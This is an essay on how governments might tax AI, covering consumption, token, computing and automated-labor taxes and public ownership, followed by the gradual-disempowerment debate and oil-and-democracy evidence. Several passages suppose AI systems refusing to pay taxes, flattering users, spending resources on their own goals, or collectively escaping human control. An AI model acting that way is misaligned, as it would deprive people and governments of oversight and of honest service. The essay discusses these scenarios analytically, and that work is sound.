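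Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax in what they call stage one, when people earn little from work but still do most of the consuming, because, unlike a tax on investment returns, it doesn't penalize saving. Suppose someone can spend 100 now, or invest it at 5 percent for ten years and spend 163. A tax that takes 20 percent of whatever people spend leaves 80 now or 130 later, so waiting still brings 63 percent more. A 20 percent tax on each year's return leaves 100 now or 148 later, which cuts the reward for waiting to 48 percent.

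Korinek and Lockwood roughly calculate that a tax that added 37.5 percent to the price of everything people consume would raise as much as all US taxes do today. High rates would lead people to buy from sellers who evade the tax and to do more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax ordinary investment returns only when the consumption tax can't go any higher.

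People without wages gain no power from a consumption tax. If they live on government payments, taxing what they buy only takes back some of what the government paid them, so new money has to come from taxing what owners spend. The tax stops working when owners and their AI systems reinvest almost everything. If a country produces 1,000 billion and people consume only 200 billion, raising 250 billion would take a 125 percent tax on consumption.

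In stage two, AI systems hold most of the capital and reinvest their earnings in more of it, such as data centers and robots. Korinek and Lockwood compare this capital to a growing tree and ask how much the government should harvest each year. In their simplest model, the best tax rate on the capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If people are less willing to wait for later gains and the capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent.

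Suppose AI capital has just grown from 1,000 to 1,200 billion. A 4 percent harvest takes 48 billion and an 11 percent harvest takes 132 billion. But the capital grows faster at the lower rate, so the 4 percent harvest brings in more money each year from the fifteenth year on.

The model assumes that the AI system will pay the harvest tax. A system that owned all the capital and made all the investment decisions would be better able to refuse than any company is today. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building the harvest tax on the corporate income tax, but the corporate tax now nearly exempts the ordinary return on investment, which the harvest tax would have to collect.

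### The instruments side by side

Whoever pays a tax to the government may not bear its cost. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a company can pass a tax on through higher prices. How much it can pass on depends on the competition it faces and how easily its customers can do without its product. The last column of the table lists anyone other than AI's owners who would gain something they could withhold.

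| Instrument | What the government measures | Who probably pays in the end | How they avoid it | Who else could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Sales to final buyers | Consumers, including owners when they spend | Buying abroad or off the books | Nobody new |
| Profit and capital gains tax | Company profits; gains when owners sell | Mostly shareholders | Booking profits abroad; not selling | Nobody new |
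| Token tax | AI output that suppliers bill for | AI's users, or suppliers if competition holds prices down | Running a model in-house | Cloud companies that keep the records |
| Computing tax | Chips, computing time or electricity | Data-center operators and their customers | Building elsewhere | Places with land and power |
| Tax on automated labor | Layoffs, or an estimate of what AI's work is worth | Employers and their customers | Never hiring in the first place | Employees, slightly |
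| Public ownership | Shares handed over | Existing shareholders | Moving abroad or staying below a size limit | Whoever votes the shares |

### Profits that leave the country

Taxes on profits and capital gains work best in the countries where the companies and their owners are based. If the example firm is German and its AI supplier is Californian, the 1.5 million the firm pays the supplier each year lowers the firm's taxable profit in Germany, while the supplier earns its profit in California.

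*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country in this position. In the model, corporate taxes, robot taxes and token taxes largely miss the profit that foreign owners earn from their AI models. A charge on the payment itself does reach that profit, either as a digital services tax on the supplier's local revenue or as a withholding tax on money leaving the country. The simulation compares taxes under its own assumptions and doesn't forecast revenue, but its finding about which taxes reach the profit also applies to the German firm. However, a 3 percent charge on the firm's payments would raise 45,000 a year, compared with the 1.4 million in tax that the 40 dismissed workers used to pay.

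The supplier's home government may also object. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) recount in *Position* that the United States threatened European countries with tariffs when they introduced digital services taxes. They suggest that groups of countries act together, since a large market is harder to threaten.

### Tokens and computing

Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on what AI suppliers charge for tokens, the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that AI models process. The tax would be collected in the country where the customer is, and small AI companies would be exempt.

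An AI company could underreport its tokens, hide those a model uses while reasoning, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. To catch this, Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the count from outside. If that fails, the tax office would charge for a typical amount of use, and as a last resort auditors would look inside the model. Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as easy to audit but concede that nobody has yet solved the first two steps. Some AI companies run their own data centers, so they would be checking themselves. A business that runs a freely available model on its own machines sends nobody a token bill.

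A fixed charge per token would be worse than a percentage. Wossnig reports Dave Friedman's objections that AI companies decide how to split text into tokens and that token prices have been falling extremely fast. If a charge starts at 10 percent of the price and the price then falls by 90 percent, the charge equals the new price. A percentage tax avoids that problem, but its revenue falls with the price.

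The bigger difficulty is whom to tax. Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting business use, because taxing what firms buy for production makes production less efficient. This is sound tax design, but the example firm is a business, so it would pay no token tax on the AI that replaced its 40 workers. A consumption tax would still capture some of the value when the firm's customers bought its products. A token tax only on people using AI at home would miss most of the automation it was meant to make up for.

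Taxing business use as well would still raise little at today's prices. A 10 percent tax on the $105 billion of annualized revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by August would raise about $10.5 billion, or 0.2 percent of federal revenue. The same tax would raise $150,000 a year from the example firm's use of AI. The government lost $413,000 when the firm replaced its workers with a domestic supplier's AI, so the rate would have to be nearly 28 percent to replace the lost revenue.

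A tax on computing operations is easier to check, but if engineers halve the operations a task needs, the tax on it halves, even if the task replaces as much human work as before. Electricity use is even easier to check because utilities already meter it. Faivre and Cen note that an electricity tax also covers the training of models and companies' private data centers, which a token tax misses. But an electricity tax can't easily separate AI from other computing, and companies can build data centers where electricity is untaxed. A town has the most bargaining power before construction starts, when it can still refuse permission.

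### Taxing automated labor

Faivre and Cen consider a payroll tax on AI the most natural way to replace lost payroll taxes, but nobody knows how to measure the pay of an AI "worker". A government could charge the example firm for the 40 people it dismissed but, as with the tax for unemployment insurance, a competitor that never employed so many people would owe nothing. South Korea's policy, which researchers call the first robot tax, works through a tax credit for investment in automation, so the government doesn't have to count robots.

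Supporters of a tax on AI services want to remove an incentive to automate. Wossnig puts taxes at about a third of the cost of employing someone in OECD countries, while an AI system that does the same job is taxed much less. The example firm saves so much by automating that a modest tax wouldn't change its decision. A 10 percent tax on its AI services would cut the saving from 2.5 million to 2.35 million, and it would take a 167 percent tax to eliminate it. Where the saving is small, the tax might keep people in their jobs and give them slightly more bargaining power.

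Taxing technology that replaces workers can also steer companies toward developing technology that helps workers, according to research by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz that Korinek and Lockwood cite. Steering them this way stops being useful once human work has lost most of its value.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that, in its model, the government should subsidize AI until office workers start to consider manual jobs, then tax AI and subsidize manual work. The government wants to narrow the gap between the two groups, but it can't observe what each person is capable of, so the better-paid can escape some tax by working less. While office workers are better paid, AI narrows the gap by lowering their wages relative to manual workers'. Once office pay has fallen so far that manual jobs look attractive, more AI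 widens the gap in the other direction.

A universal basic income doesn't change this result. But Growiec and colleagues study what is fair and efficient between two groups of workers. Their model has no separate class of AI owners and doesn't determine how high the tax should be. A government that was losing wage taxes to AI companies' shareholders could have good reason to tax AI even before any office workers considered retraining for manual jobs such as plumbing.

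### Do these taxes slow investment?

The think tank ITIF opposes taxes on automation because they slow investment. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax making AI more expensive to develop or adopt could reduce productivity growth and lead companies to move data centers, research or reported profits to countries with lower taxes.

The damage a tax does depends on which part of the return it takes. Suppose a data center costs 100 and would earn 8 a year, while investors could get 7 elsewhere. A 20 percent tax on the full return leaves them 6.4, so they don't build it. If the government taxes only the return above 7, they build it even at an 80 percent rate, because they keep 7.2. Economists call that extra return a rent, and Korinek and Lockwood would tax it heavily.

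Rents are hard to recognize in a risky industry. Suppose investors put 10 into each of five AI companies. Four fail and the fifth returns 60, for a profit of 50 that looks like a large rent. If the government takes half of that profit, the investors get back only 35 of the 50 they put in, and they won't invest next time. If it also refunds half of the 40 they lost on the other four, they get back 55 and gain 5 overall, but most finance ministers would be reluctant to defend those refunds in public.

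The objection is strong against taxes on chips and robots, and against profit taxes that ignore losses. It is much weaker against taxes on sales to consumers, because a company can't escape those by moving its data center. Slower automation would also keep more wages in the tax base for a while, but the economy would grow somewhat less.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

Both companies have published ideas about taxes they would have to pay. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income or on "sustained AI-driven returns", and said governments could explore "taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Angelo (2026), *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*). It also proposed a public wealth fund, paid for partly by AI companies, that would give citizens dividends, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam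 Altman, presented these as ideas for discussion and said some would be bad. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* judged many of them politically implausible unless AI causes severe disruption.

Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that sorts policies by how high unemployment rises. New taxes appear only in the worst case, when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. These include a higher capital gains tax, broad consumption taxes, and levies on AI use measured by tokens, computing or revenue. Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate any of them but is willing to pay its fair share. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of AI models, according to Wossnig. Such a levy would have cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion on its revenue for the 12 months to September.

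The companies' interests show mostly in when the taxes would start and who else would pay them. A tax on "sustained" returns collects nothing from a company that is still making losses. A general rise in capital gains tax spreads the cost over shareholders in every industry, while a token tax falls on AI companies and their customers. Waiting for record unemployment would also leave AI companies untaxed during the years in which they grow fastest and gain political influence. The companies' interests don't make the proposals wrong, and Korinek and Lockwood, who don't run an AI company, also prefer broad taxes to special ones.

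### What governments had done by December 2026

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes that American cities, states or the federal government could use, from taxes on data centers' water to taxes on robotaxis, but very few are law. Virginia's legislature approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use, which Faivre and Cen believe is the first of its kind in the United States. Ohio and Utah have moved to limit or attach conditions to the tax breaks they give data centers. No national tax on tokens or automated labor appears to have been in force anywhere by December.

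Several members of Congress have made proposals:

- Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June for a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The plan includes dividends and money for housing (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)).
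- Another bill would tax AI tokens and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, as Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports.
- Senator Mark Kelly proposed legislation in September for an "AI Horizon Fund" that would use taxes on technology companies to help workers (Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026)).
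- Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued for an excise tax on the energy that data centers use. It is among the ideas in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation, so they have an easier route than most AI regulation. But they give a well-funded industry a reason to lobby for exemptions.

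### A dividend or a share

Public ownership differs from the other instruments because the government's income rises automatically if AI companies become very profitable. Korinek and Lockwood treat it as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares pay little, but the government can still tax wages.

At today's values, a fund that owned half of Anthropic would not replace wages. Its stake would be worth about $480 billion at the $965 billion valuation investors gave the company in May. If the fund paid out 2 percent of that a year, each of roughly 340 million Americans would get $28. The fund would probably have to sell shares to pay even that much while the company makes operating losses.

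A fund of this size could give the government great influence over the companies. If its shares carried votes, half the votes would be enough to block most decisions. The officials who run the fund would hold this power. Citizens who receive the dividend would have no shares to sell and no vote at the companies' annual meetings.

Suppose a fund holds shares worth 10,000 for each citizen and pays everyone 400 a year. A new government that wants the money for something else can halve the payment in its next budget. If citizens owned the shares directly, their income in the first year would be the same, but the government would have to take their shares or tax their dividends to get the money. Courts generally protect property better than benefits, and people notice when a government takes their shares.

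Anthropic's framework proposes something close to the second arrangement. The federal government already puts money into investment accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend such accounts to young adults and to workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood call such broad ownership Universal Basic Capital.

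The main problem is the size of the accounts. An account that starts with $1,000 and grows by 7 percent a year holds about $15,000 after 40 years, and withdrawing 4 percent a year would give its owner about $600 annually. At that rate, an annual income of $20,000 would require $500,000 per person. Anthropic accepts that the accounts grow slowly and can't make up for permanent job losses that come soon, which is why it wants to start them before unemployment rises.

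Ownership also gives small shareholders less control than it seems to. A founder with special voting shares can outvote millions of them, and if they hold their shares through a fund, the fund's managers usually vote on their behalf. People who need cash will sell, most likely to buyers who are already rich, leaving them with neither a wage nor a share. The law could forbid selling, but then someone who had lost a job couldn't use the shares to pay for retraining or moving to find work, two of the uses Anthropic has in mind.

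## The argument from lost dependence to human disempowerment

A government could replace every dollar it now collects from wages and still have less reason to listen to the people who used to earn them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this worry into an argument that humanity as a whole could permanently lose its influence, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

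1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work.
2. AI reduces the need for that work.
3. When people's work matters less, their votes and purchases also lose force.
4. Losing influence over the economy makes people lose influence over the state, and the reverse.
5. People therefore end up unable to command resources or affect what happens.

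When someone buys a cup of coffee, farmers, shippers and baristas work for a stranger because she can pay, and she can pay because somebody needs her work. If AI does her work instead, she can still choose between cafés but has less money to spend.

A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that people overlook it because nobody has lived without it. Once officials need citizens less, they risk less by ignoring them. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws, interpret them and recommend which ones to pass.

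The losses spread because money and political power affect each other. A company that profits from replacing employees can spend some of the profit on lobbying for rules that let it replace more of them. The obvious remedy, taxing the company and paying the money out to everyone, makes citizens depend for their income on a government that no longer relies on them for revenue.

Irwin and colleagues cite the argument as a reason to pass a token tax early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But revenue from a token tax doesn't come from citizens' work, so the tax could support people's incomes while also weakening that incentive.

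### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Suppose a country produces 1,000 billion a year and its people spend 700 billion of that on what they want. AI then raises output to 10,000 billion, and people spend 1,400 billion. They consume twice as much as before, but their share of output has fallen from 70 to 14 percent. Most of the rest might go into building data centers for AI systems to use. People are richer but have less say over what the economy does, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

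In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though their country looks rich. If competition from data centers for land and energy triples the price of necessities, a household whose income has doubled can buy a third less of them than before.

The same distinction applies to governments. Under relative disempowerment, citizens might have little crime, excellent public services and regular elections that change almost nothing. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would treat them as a nuisance or a threat. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom produce more art and reach wider audiences than ever but have little influence over the countries they live in.

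Rising pay wouldn't rule out either outcome. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model of full automation in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do every task.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back, and notes that depending on AI does not necessarily lead to this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses "situational disempowerment" for a smaller problem, in which individual users' reliance on a chatbot distorts their beliefs or value judgments. This can happen even with full employment.

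### Governments and firms that no longer need people

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the power of those at the top. The financial reason is weaker in a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and taxes its people little. Drago and Laine expect governments that live on AI revenue to have the same incentive to neglect their people.

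Suppose educating a child costs a government 100,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by 500,000. At a 35 percent tax rate, the government collects an extra 175,000, for a net gain of 75,000. If AI halves those extra earnings, the government collects only 87,500 and loses 12,500. This invented example ignores interest, but it shows that the financial case for a school can disappear while its graduates are still earning. Drago and Laine accept that parents would still want human teachers, but they doubt that anyone with money would have a reason to pay for the school.

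Companies have similar incentives. Silicon Valley firms gave their engineers free meals and did their laundry because the engineers could easily leave for a competitor, and a firm that doesn't need engineers can drop both.

A government that wanted to be generous might also fear falling behind its rivals. Drago and Laine cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm far more people, which spread power, and economic inequality fell. If rulers share power with the people they need in order to win, a state that spends its AI revenue on a basic income could lose to one that spends it on more AI.

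Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how a few companies could become powerful enough for this to happen. The scenario is a deliberate worst case, not a forecast. In it, governments that want growth and fear China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, then help finance and guard them. With cheap capital and light regulation, the companies buy up large parts of other industries, such as energy and logistics.

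AI companies could also raise prices once their customers depend on them. The example firm pays 1.5 million a year for AI services that replaced 4 million in wages. Once its former staff have found other work and it has rebuilt its operations around AI, the supplier could raise the price to almost 4 million and take nearly all of the saving. The power to stop production would also have passed from workers to the owners of the AI that replaced them. Carvalho adds that these companies could cut off a firm they disliked, or halt production across a whole country, as a national strike does.

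Most of this market power disappears if AI is cheap and easy to copy. But Carvalho thinks rich people could still stop needing everyone else. Europe's elites agreed to share wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because unrest threatened their safety and their factories. A family that owns a car factory today pays tax on its profits, employs people who pay tax on their wages, and buys food and services from others. If the family converts the factory to make robots that farm its land and clean its house, the family sells nothing and employs nobody. Even a consumption tax would miss most of what the family consumes.

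Carvalho expects governments that are losing income tax to strike a deal with the AI companies, which would pay more tax and gain a say in how governments spend it.

### How this differs from ordinary inequality

Ordinary inequality leaves the losers with something the winners need. For example, if a factory owner's share of income rises from 30 to 50 percent, the workers can still stop the factory by refusing to work.

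| | Who loses influence | Who gains it | Do the winners still need the losers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inequality | Poorer people | Richer people | Yes, as workers and customers |
| Drago and Laine | Most people | Governments and companies | Less and less |
| Carvalho | Most people | Owners of AI and their allies in government | Hardly at all |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly everyone | Perhaps no human being | There may be no human winners |

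In both Drago and Laine's account and Carvalho's, some people win. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that even company owners and heads of government could lose control, because competition would push them to hand one decision after another to AI.

### Retired people have power without working

Retired people produce little for sale, yet American politicians protect Social Security and Medicare more carefully than unemployment benefits. Older people's influence has also been growing, because far more people now live to 80 or 90 and fewer are born, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’* (2026). If influence depended on work, older people's influence should have been shrinking.

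In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. He argues that someone with no skills to sell should care mainly about whether the locals obey laws that protect property. If robots used the same law to settle their own disputes, humans could live comfortably on their savings.

Today's retirees, however, live among people who still work. A 40-year-old nurse may support public pensions because she expects to receive one, or because she would otherwise have to support her parents. If nobody's work mattered, retirees would lose allies like her. People who live only on savings also can't earn more if they lose them, as workers can, so the law Hanson relies on would have to protect those savings every year.

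Retirees keep influence without working, which disproves the crude version of the argument that people have influence only in proportion to what they produce. But their example can't show that a whole population would keep its influence without working, because no country has tried it.

### Would votes still count?

No democracy gives people extra votes for paying more tax, and people don't need a job to sue. If a government's revenue suddenly came from taxing AI profits instead of wages, its officials would still answer to the same voters. The AI researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people with formal power over the state would keep it.

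Drago and Laine accept that institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time, but expect incentives to win in the end. They treat Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, as an example that few countries can copy.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue but decide less. The British monarchy has similarly survived while losing power. The tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has no say in what it collects. But Britain's monarchs knew they were losing their powers. Charles I was executed in 1649 and James II lost his throne in 1688, both after open conflict over who should rule.

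The argument also leaves open how fast votes would lose their force. If institutions keep working for 50 years, Americans will have a dozen presidential elections to change the law. Davidson thinks a slow decline would give people time to understand the problem and respond, with AI's help. They have a better chance if they start while employers and governments still need their work, because they can then strike as well as vote.

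### People may own the capital

People could lose their wages without losing purchasing power. Davidson points out that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. Even if AI systems did earn money, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give it to humans.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge had already challenged the idea that owning capital would keep humans in control. Millidge compares humanity to Europe's landowners, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new companies that existing investors couldn't easily buy into.

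Suppose people own all of today's capital, worth 1,000 billion, and it grows by 5 percent a year. New companies that they don't own start out worth 10 billion and grow by 30 percent a year. After 25 years, people's capital is worth about 3,400 billion and the new companies about 7,100 billion. People are more than three times as rich, but their share of all capital has fallen from 99 to 32 percent.

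The industrialists who overtook the landowners were also human, which weakens the comparison. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, AI systems would have to own the new companies or run them against their owners' wishes. One reader of Millidge's essay also objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. If so, their loss was only relative.

Capital protects only the people who have some. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes an essay in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice and therefore earns the same return. If one person starts with 1 million and another with 1,000, and both fortunes grow a hundredfold, the first person is still 1,000 times as rich, and someone who started with nothing still has nothing. None of them can get ahead by working or starting a business, because AI does both better.

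Private capital could preserve humans' total purchasing power even if most people lost theirs. Who owns the capital therefore matters more than how much of it humans own in total. Accounts like those Anthropic has proposed would help if they were large enough and people could keep them.

### Police, soldiers and consent

New revenue alone does not end a government's dependence on its citizens. Most people pay their taxes and obey the law without anyone forcing them to, and even a dictator who can pay the police with oil money still needs people to turn up and do the job.

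Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt has led some oil monarchies, including Oman, to build welfare states. They argue against relying on this because the rulers still gain nothing financially from looking after people, can take back what they gave once the danger passes, and could use AI surveillance and armed drones to spot and defeat a revolt.

Only the last of these reasons is specific to AI, and it concerns machines that replace soldiers and police rather than clerks. A country could lose most of its office jobs and still have a government that needs its citizens' cooperation. A government could also automate its security forces while most people still have jobs. People would then be less able to resist, but the labor share would not show it.

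People may also start resisting long before AI replaces them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes the problem worse but leaving out feedback that slows it down, such as political conflict and organized opposition. Jedlička expects some of the largest disruptions to come from people's reactions to the AI they think is coming.

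Kulveit and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that people and organizations that resist will lose out to those that don't. This argument is persuasive for a company that has to match its competitors' costs, but less so for a large country, which can accept slower growth for many years before a rival is strong enough to threaten it.

### Could everyone lose?

Davidson finds only two convincing routes to disempowerment. In one, AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its users and developers don't want. In the other, a small group of people ends up with most of the power.

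A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. Davidson sees little reason why they would keep competing if truthful AI advisers warned them that they were about to lose control. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which every human loses despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen is "very far from convinced" for other reasons. He asks when humans were ever in control, and expects AI to be cheap enough for many people to own. He adds that any individual is already helpless against the rest of society acting together, yet societies seldom gang up on anyone except extreme criminals. He also thinks AI systems in China and America are unlikely to conspire against humanity.

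The argument doesn't assume a conspiracy. If data-center operators each outbid households for electricity, they can leave a town unable to afford it without coordinating. A single person whose work nobody needs is safe partly because everyone else relies on the same laws, but a whole population in that position may have less of this protection.

Davidson also tried to build the most plausible scenario in which everyone loses. It includes about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells the truth, and people get used to AI systems spending resources on goals of their own. The scenario requires AI to be somewhat misaligned, but not to seek power.

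The better-supported conclusion is that most people could lose influence to a few. This would fall short of disempowering humanity as a whole, but it would go beyond ordinary inequality because the few would not need everyone else.

### What a pension shortfall or a failed strike would support

The four institutions are relevant to different steps of the argument, and each can also decline for reasons unrelated to AI.

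| Institution | What might happen | What it would support | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | Taxes on AI replace taxes on wages | The government needs people's work less | Lawmakers prefer to tax profits |
| Social insurance | A pension scheme runs short | The scheme relied on wages, and they have shrunk | Ageing and low birth rates |
| Training levy | Firms and governments stop training beginners | They invest less in people they don't expect to need | A hiring slump |
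| Union | A strike fails because AI keeps production going | Workers have lost a way to influence their employer | Poor organization or a court order |

A pension shortfall supports only the early steps of the argument, that an institution relied on human work and that firms now pay for less of it. While the shortfall lasts, the government still depends on wages and has good reason to protect jobs. That dependence ends when the government finds the money elsewhere. If it does so because retirees would otherwise vote it out, that is evidence that voters still have influence over it.

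A failed strike is closer to human disempowerment, because the strikers have lost influence as well as money. But they have lost influence over only one employer, and they may still be able to elect a government that regulates that employer.

The important evidence on training is whether anyone keeps paying for it when the return is low. Britain currently pays employers to take on young people, the opposite of what Drago and Laine would predict if the government no longer needed young people. However, the British government still gets much of its revenue from wages, so its incentives haven't changed much yet.

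We could conclude that votes had stopped influencing governments only if a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes started refusing them things it used to concede. None of the four events would justify that conclusion.

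## Whether taxing people makes governments answer to them

Drago and Laine's comparison with rentier states relies on an older claim that a government has to bargain with its people if it needs their taxes, but not if it can fund itself from other sources.

Suppose a king wants money for a war. If he takes it by force, he collects 100 from his subjects but spends 40 on the soldiers who collect it. If he lets an assembly of taxpayers approve his taxes, they hand over 80 willingly and collection costs only 5. The king then has 75 to spend instead of 60, and his subjects pay 80 instead of 100, but he has to give the assembly a say in what he does. If he later opens a silver mine that brings in 500 a year, the extra 15 may no longer be worth giving the assembly that say.

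The bargain works only if taxpayers can make taxes hard to collect by force, by hiding their wealth, moving it or rebelling. The political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that owners of movable wealth therefore get the most from the bargain. A merchant can ship his money abroad, which a farmer can't do with a field. Modern employees are more like the farmer because withholding makes their wages easy to tax, so the theory implies that they have less say in government.

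### Kings and parliaments

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war forced European rulers to tax more widely, and that their subjects' resistance won concessions. Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) describes rulers who want as much revenue as possible but find it cheaper to win cooperation than to coerce everyone. England fits this account well. In 1297 Edward I, short of money for his wars, promised not to levy certain taxes without the consent of the realm.

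The main difficulty with the account is that a link between high taxes and representation can't show which produced the other. In England, representation came before high taxes. Parliament gained firm control over the Crown after 1688, and the Crown's yearly revenue then rose from about £2 million to about £4 million by 1700. The example of the king allows for this order, since his subjects pay willingly only once they have an assembly.

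Representation may also have had other origins. The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis argues that England's parliament grew strong because its kings were powerful enough to make the nobles attend. *Building State and Citizen*, an early draft of a study of taxation in Congo, cites the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, who suggest that elites sometimes extended the vote to justify taxes for public projects they already wanted.

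Imperial China taxed millions of peasants for centuries without giving them a parliament, so broad taxation does not always lead governments to share power. Some writers claim much more than the history supports. The archaeologist Gary Feinman, in *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation*, calls a government's source of revenue the strongest predictor of whether people share power, but gives no data.

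Many workers in Britain and the United States could vote before their wages were taxed, which is evidence against the idea that taxes on wages gave them political influence. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, and the United States extended it to women in 1920. Most of these new voters paid no income tax, which reached ordinary workers in both countries only during the Second World War. They did pay taxes on goods such as beer and tobacco, but their grandparents had paid those too, and most of them couldn't vote. Military service, strikes and the fear of unrest are more likely explanations. If so, a government could stop taxing wages without weakening what won workers the vote, but not if it also stopped needing them as workers and soldiers.

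### Oil and democracy across countries

Oil states offer a more direct test, because their governments can spend a lot while taxing people little. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic. He proposed three explanations, only the first of which is about taxation: rulers can use oil money to keep taxes low and buy support, they can use it to pay for repression, and oil wealth does not bring the social changes that usually come with growth. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross reviewed later research and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

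Comparing countries can mislead if something else, such as a history of weak institutions, makes a country both undemocratic and dependent on oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800. Comparing Venezuela across decades, for example, rules out any fixed feature of the country as the explanation.

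In one study of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, democracy tended to decline as resource income rose in eight countries and to increase in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In the study's main statistical model, which covered 163 countries, more oil income went with slightly more democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reran this analysis with the same data and reached a different conclusion. They objected that most of those two centuries contain almost no information about oil. No country produced even $100 of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, until 1918, and only four did in 1949. For decades after that, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50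 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

The next table gives their figures for the yearly chance that a country became a democracy. An oil producer here is a country with more than $100 of oil income per person.

| Period | Countries without oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the rates in the last row, an autocracy without oil had about a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, and one with oil had about a 29 percent chance. Among countries with more than $500 of oil income per person, the yearly rate was only 0.74 percent. After 1980, many other autocracies became democracies, but the rate for oil producers hardly changed and most of them stayed autocratic.

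This also explains how Haber and Menaldo could find oil states becoming more democratic. If oil states rise from 30 to 40 on a 100-point scale while other countries rise from 40 to 65, comparing the oil states only with their own past makes oil look harmless. Andersen and Ross somewhat overstate this objection, because Haber and Menaldo also compared oil states with neighbors that had no oil. When Andersen and Ross reran a version of that test, the link between oil and democracy again became more negative after 1980, and the change was statistically significant in three of four versions.

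The size of the effect depends heavily on which year is used as the turning point. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the turning point is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984. In the version closest to Haber and Menaldo's, which looks only one year ahead, the overall effect after the turning point is indistinguishable from zero if that year is 1980, but clearly negative if it is 1982 or later. Oil explains at most about a third of one percent of the changes in democracy within countries since 1945, or perhaps 4.5 percent within the oil-rich autocracies that it could plausibly affect.

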